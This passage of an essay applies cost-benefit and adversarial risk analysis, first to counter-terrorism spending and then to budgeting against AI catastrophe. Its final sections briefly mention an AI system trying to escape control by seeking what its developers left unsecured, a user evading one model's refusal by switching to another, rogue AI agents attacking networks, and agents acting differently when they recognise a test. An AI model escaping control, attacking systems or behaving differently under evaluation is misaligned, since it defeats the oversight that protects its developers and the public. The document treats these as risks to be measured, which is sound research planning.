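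Suppose a programme puts missile jammers on airliners and prepares airports to reopen quickly after an attack. The expected annual loss is the chance of an attempt that year, times the chance that it succeeds, times the loss from a successful attack.

| Case | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 4% | 50% | $10 billion | $200 million |
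| Programme that deters nobody | 4% | 20% | $8 billion | $64 million |
| Programme that halves attempts | 2% | 20% | $8 billion | $32 million |

In a static analysis, the programme would save $136 million a year, and deterrence appears to add another $32 million. But terrorists who give up on missiles may attack trains instead. If they all do, and each attempt causes an average of $2 billion of harm, the extra expected loss is $40 million a year. Deterrence then produces a net loss of $8 million a year, which reduces the programme's total savings to $128 million a year.

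In this case jammers would still be worth considering, because most of their benefit comes from stopping missiles. A visible guard post whose benefit was mostly deterrence would be a much riskier purchase. CREATE separates the two benefits, so a planner can see which one a measure mainly provides and test the uncertain one separately.

Adversarial risk analysis still requires the analyst to estimate how likely the adversary is to make each move, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a recurrent problem with the method.

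### Should attackers have probabilities at all?

Some specialists think estimating such probabilities is a mistake. The argument became heated over a DHS model of biological terrorism, which relied on experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to take each step. In 2008 a National Research Council panel advised against using the model for decisions until DHS had corrected it. In 2010 the Council found that the model still required far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of bioterrorism could support.

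Parnell and colleagues (2010) proposed replacing the fixed probabilities with an attacker who makes decisions. The defender first chooses what to protect against. The attacker sees this choice and then picks the most harmful attack still available.

The change can reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose terrorists can release disease A, which would kill 10,000 people, or disease B, which would kill 8,000. For the same money, the government can buy a vaccine that cuts deaths from A to 1,000 or a treatment that cuts deaths from either disease by a quarter. The table shows how many deaths each defence would prevent per attack, depending on how often attackers choose the disease that would kill more people once the government has acted.

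| How often attackers choose the deadlier disease | Vaccine against A | Treatment for both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (they choose at random) | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| 80% | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 2,500 |

With fixed probabilities of 50% for each disease, the vaccine looks twice as good as the treatment. Against an attacker who always makes the deadliest choice, the treatment is better, because the vaccine mostly leads the attacker to switch to disease B.

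According to the National Research Council, Garrick and colleagues (2004) argued, reasonably, that probabilistic methods can be extended to cover deliberate choices. An analyst can assign one set of attack probabilities before the vaccine and another after it, as in the 80% row. Other specialists defend traditional methods when the scenario is narrow enough, and the committee gives the missile threat to airliners as a possible example. It also acknowledges that full game-theoretic models can't yet handle realistically complex problems, and that their assumptions about attackers are open to question.

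In the disease example, the treatment is the better purchase only if attackers choose the deadlier disease more than 91% of the time. A terrorist group may know how to produce only one of the diseases, or may misjudge which is deadlier, so a model that assumes attackers choose perfectly could also give the wrong answer. A compromise called adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption that each side knows what the other wants.

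An attack probability that stays the same whatever the defender does seems hard to justify, but official tools have continued to make this kind of assumption. Mueller and Stewart describe RAND's 2012 evaluation of a DHS tool for aviation security. The tool had thousands of inputs, assumed that no attack could be deterred, and took so long to run that nobody could do even a superficial check of how the results changed with the assumptions. A simple model of an attacker choosing among three targets would probably have been more useful.

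### What counter-terrorism spending has returned

Analysts can also compare losses before and after a large increase in spending, without estimating the attack rate. Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008) did this for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways to spend money on world problems. According to Blomberg's *Perspective Paper on Transnational Terrorism Policies* (2008), they found that extra spending on homeland security returned 4 to 10 cents per dollar.

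One study compared transnational terrorism in 2002–2006 with 1990–2001. Attacks fell by 34%, although deaths rose by 67 a year. The study estimated that without the fall in attacks, terrorism would have cost the affected countries about $83 billion in lost output over five years, so a 34% reduction was worth about $28 billion. The extra security cost between $298 billion and $695 billion, depending on the assumed spending by countries other than the United States and Britain.

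Blomberg repeated the exercise with somewhat different methods and costs, and also estimated the returns on three alternatives.

| Policy | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| Homeland security as practised | 7 to 15 cents |
| Military action against terrorists | 8 to 19 cents |
| More economic aid | 5 to 10 cents |
| International cooperation against named groups | 26 cents or $1.06 |

International cooperation was the only policy that Sandler, Arce and Enders found worthwhile. Blomberg includes the cost of work by bodies such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund, and of freezing terrorists' funds. He calculates that each dollar spent returns $1.06 if the benefit is measured as lost output avoided, but only 26 cents if it is measured as what people would pay to avoid the risk. The higher return is consistent with the earlier argument for leaving attackers with fewer resources, but it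 is weak support because the result depends so much on the method.

Sandler, Arce and Enders found that homeland security returned 4 to 10 cents per dollar over five years. Petkov's five-year estimate for mitigation, $1.13 per dollar, is 11 to 28 times as high. Good flood and wind projects return two to five dollars per dollar, or 20 to 125 times the homeland security figure, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets selected projects over their whole lives against an entire security programme over five years.

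This gap exists mainly because the programme was expensive compared with the losses it could prevent, not because attackers adapted. Even if the extra spending had ended transnational terrorism completely, it would have saved about $83 billion, or at most 28 cents per dollar. The estimate already accounts for some adaptation because it counts attacks in many countries, so an attack that moved from one to another would not appear as a saving. It would not capture a shift from transnational to domestic terrorism.

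These estimates have two serious limitations. Many things besides security changed after 2001, and Blomberg warns that the assumptions about what caused the fall in attacks are almost surely too strong. The estimates also leave out any catastrophe that the spending prevented. If the spending stopped one more attack on the scale of September 11, which Mueller and Stewart value at $200 billion, the return would rise to between 33 and 77 cents on the dollar. Stopping two such attacks in five years would raise it above a dollar on the low estimate of costs. Someone who believes that two such attacks nearly happened can reject the conclusion that the spending returned less than it cost, though there is little public evidence for that belief.

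### How much to spend against existential risk from AI

The most extreme AI risks have no past losses to compare. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what people pay to reduce other risks of death. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger would arrive within twenty years, spending about 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified.

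Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He notes that many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that high.

In his model, which develops this calculation, society can give up some consumption now to improve its chance of surviving. Under most of the assumptions he tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if no value is placed on future generations. In the United States that would be roughly $300 billion a year, four times the increase in counter-terrorism spending that Mueller and Stewart criticised.

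Jones says the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removes half of it, the benefit is $50,000 per person, which justifies spending about 2.5% of GDP a year. If it removes a tenth, the limit falls to 0.5%. The full model is also sensitive to this assumption. The investment newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario* reports one version, with a risk over ten years, in which the best level of spending is about four times the US defence budget if it can halve the risk, but 5.9% of GDP if it can remove only 20%.

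Adaptation would affect the calculation through this assumption. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the two disasters Jones has in mind. In one, AI gives someone the power to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus. In the other, the AI itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. If one company's model refuses to help design a virus, the person can try another company's, so safeguards at a single company might remove much less risk than tests of its model suggest. An AI system trying to escape control could likewise look for whatever its developers had failed to secure.

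Research that prevents an AI system from having dangerous aims would leave no adversary to adapt. The effectiveness of this research is also unknown, but displacement would not reduce it in the same way. A single figure for "AI safety spending" therefore combines measures that adaptation would affect very differently.

### A break-even example for AI

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and, according to a static analysis, halves the damage from a rogue AI attack that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. On that estimate, it prevents $500 billion of loss per attack and breaks even if the yearly probability of an attack is 2%. If displacement reduces that effect to a tenth, the programme prevents $50 billion per attack and breaks even at 20%.

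| Share of the static effect that remains | Loss prevented per attack | Break-even yearly probability | Chance of at least one attack in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (deterrence stops every attack) | $1 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | $500 billion | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | $250 billion | 4% | 34% |
| 10% | $50 billion | 20% | 89% |

At 2%, the programme is worth buying for anyone who thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of such an attack in the next decade. At 20%, it is worth buying only for someone almost certain of one. People who agree about the danger from AI could therefore disagree about the programme because they have different expectations of how attackers will respond.

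This also lets a government calculate how much it should be willing to pay to learn how well a programme works. Suppose it puts the yearly probability of an attack at 5% and thinks the programme is equally likely to keep its full effect or only a tenth of it. With the full effect, the programme saves $25 billion a year, for a net gain of $15 billion. With a tenth, it saves $2.5 billion, for a net loss of $7.5 billion. The average net gain is $3.75 billion, so the government should fund the programme if it has to decide now. If a test could first show how much of its effect the programme keeps, the government would fund it only if it kept the full effect, and the average net gain would rise to $7.5 billion. The test would therefore be worth up to $3.75 billion a year.

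### Measuring how attacks respond to defence

No experiment can show how often rogue AI agents will attack. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model for predicting rare events that have never happened. It recommended working on smaller, testable parts of the problem. How an attacker responds to a defence is one such part.

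Researchers can already study how attackers respond to defences by running experiments with people. One CREATE experiment examined what makes players switch targets or give up in a simulated cyberattack game, and another examined how the perceived risk of failure deters attackers. Laboratory volunteers are imperfect stand-ins for terrorists, who may be more committed and have more to lose. With AI agents, researchers can test the same kind of system that might one day cause the harm.

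In one useful experiment, researchers would give agents ten simulated company networks of equal value and let them choose which to attack. They would protect none, three, six, nine or all ten networks, chosen at random. They would record how many blocked agents moved to another network, how many gave up, how much harm each displaced attack did and how much extra computing power it took. They could then use these results to estimate d and r in the earlier displacement correction, and check the estimates by comparing total harm across the five levels of protection.

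The researchers would also need to vary the conditions that seem to matter most. Some agents should see which networks are protected, while others should have to find out. Some should have a limited budget that each attempt draws on. Some should be allowed to exchange messages, since agents in contact with one another behaved very differently from the rest in OpenAI's 2026 incident. Live defenders should be able to detect intruders and shut them out, because losing access may be the closest thing an agent faces to arrest.

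The experiment would have to be large if most blocked attacks switch targets. Suppose 90% switch to an equally valuable target, which leaves a tenth of the programme's effect. With 100 blocked attempts, the 95% margin of error on that 90% is about six percentage points, so the break-even probability could be anywhere from 13% to 49%. With 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to between 17% and 25%. At $10 an attempt, the computing would cost about $10,000, although building realistic networks and paying people to defend them would cost far more. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, so agents that share information would have to count as a single group.

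Agents may behave differently if they recognise a test, and an agent that attacks because a researcher told it to may be more or less persistent than one pursuing its own goal. Results for one model may not hold for the next, which could be better at finding unprotected targets. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with each major new model, and planners would have to treat the measured displacement share as a temporary estimate.
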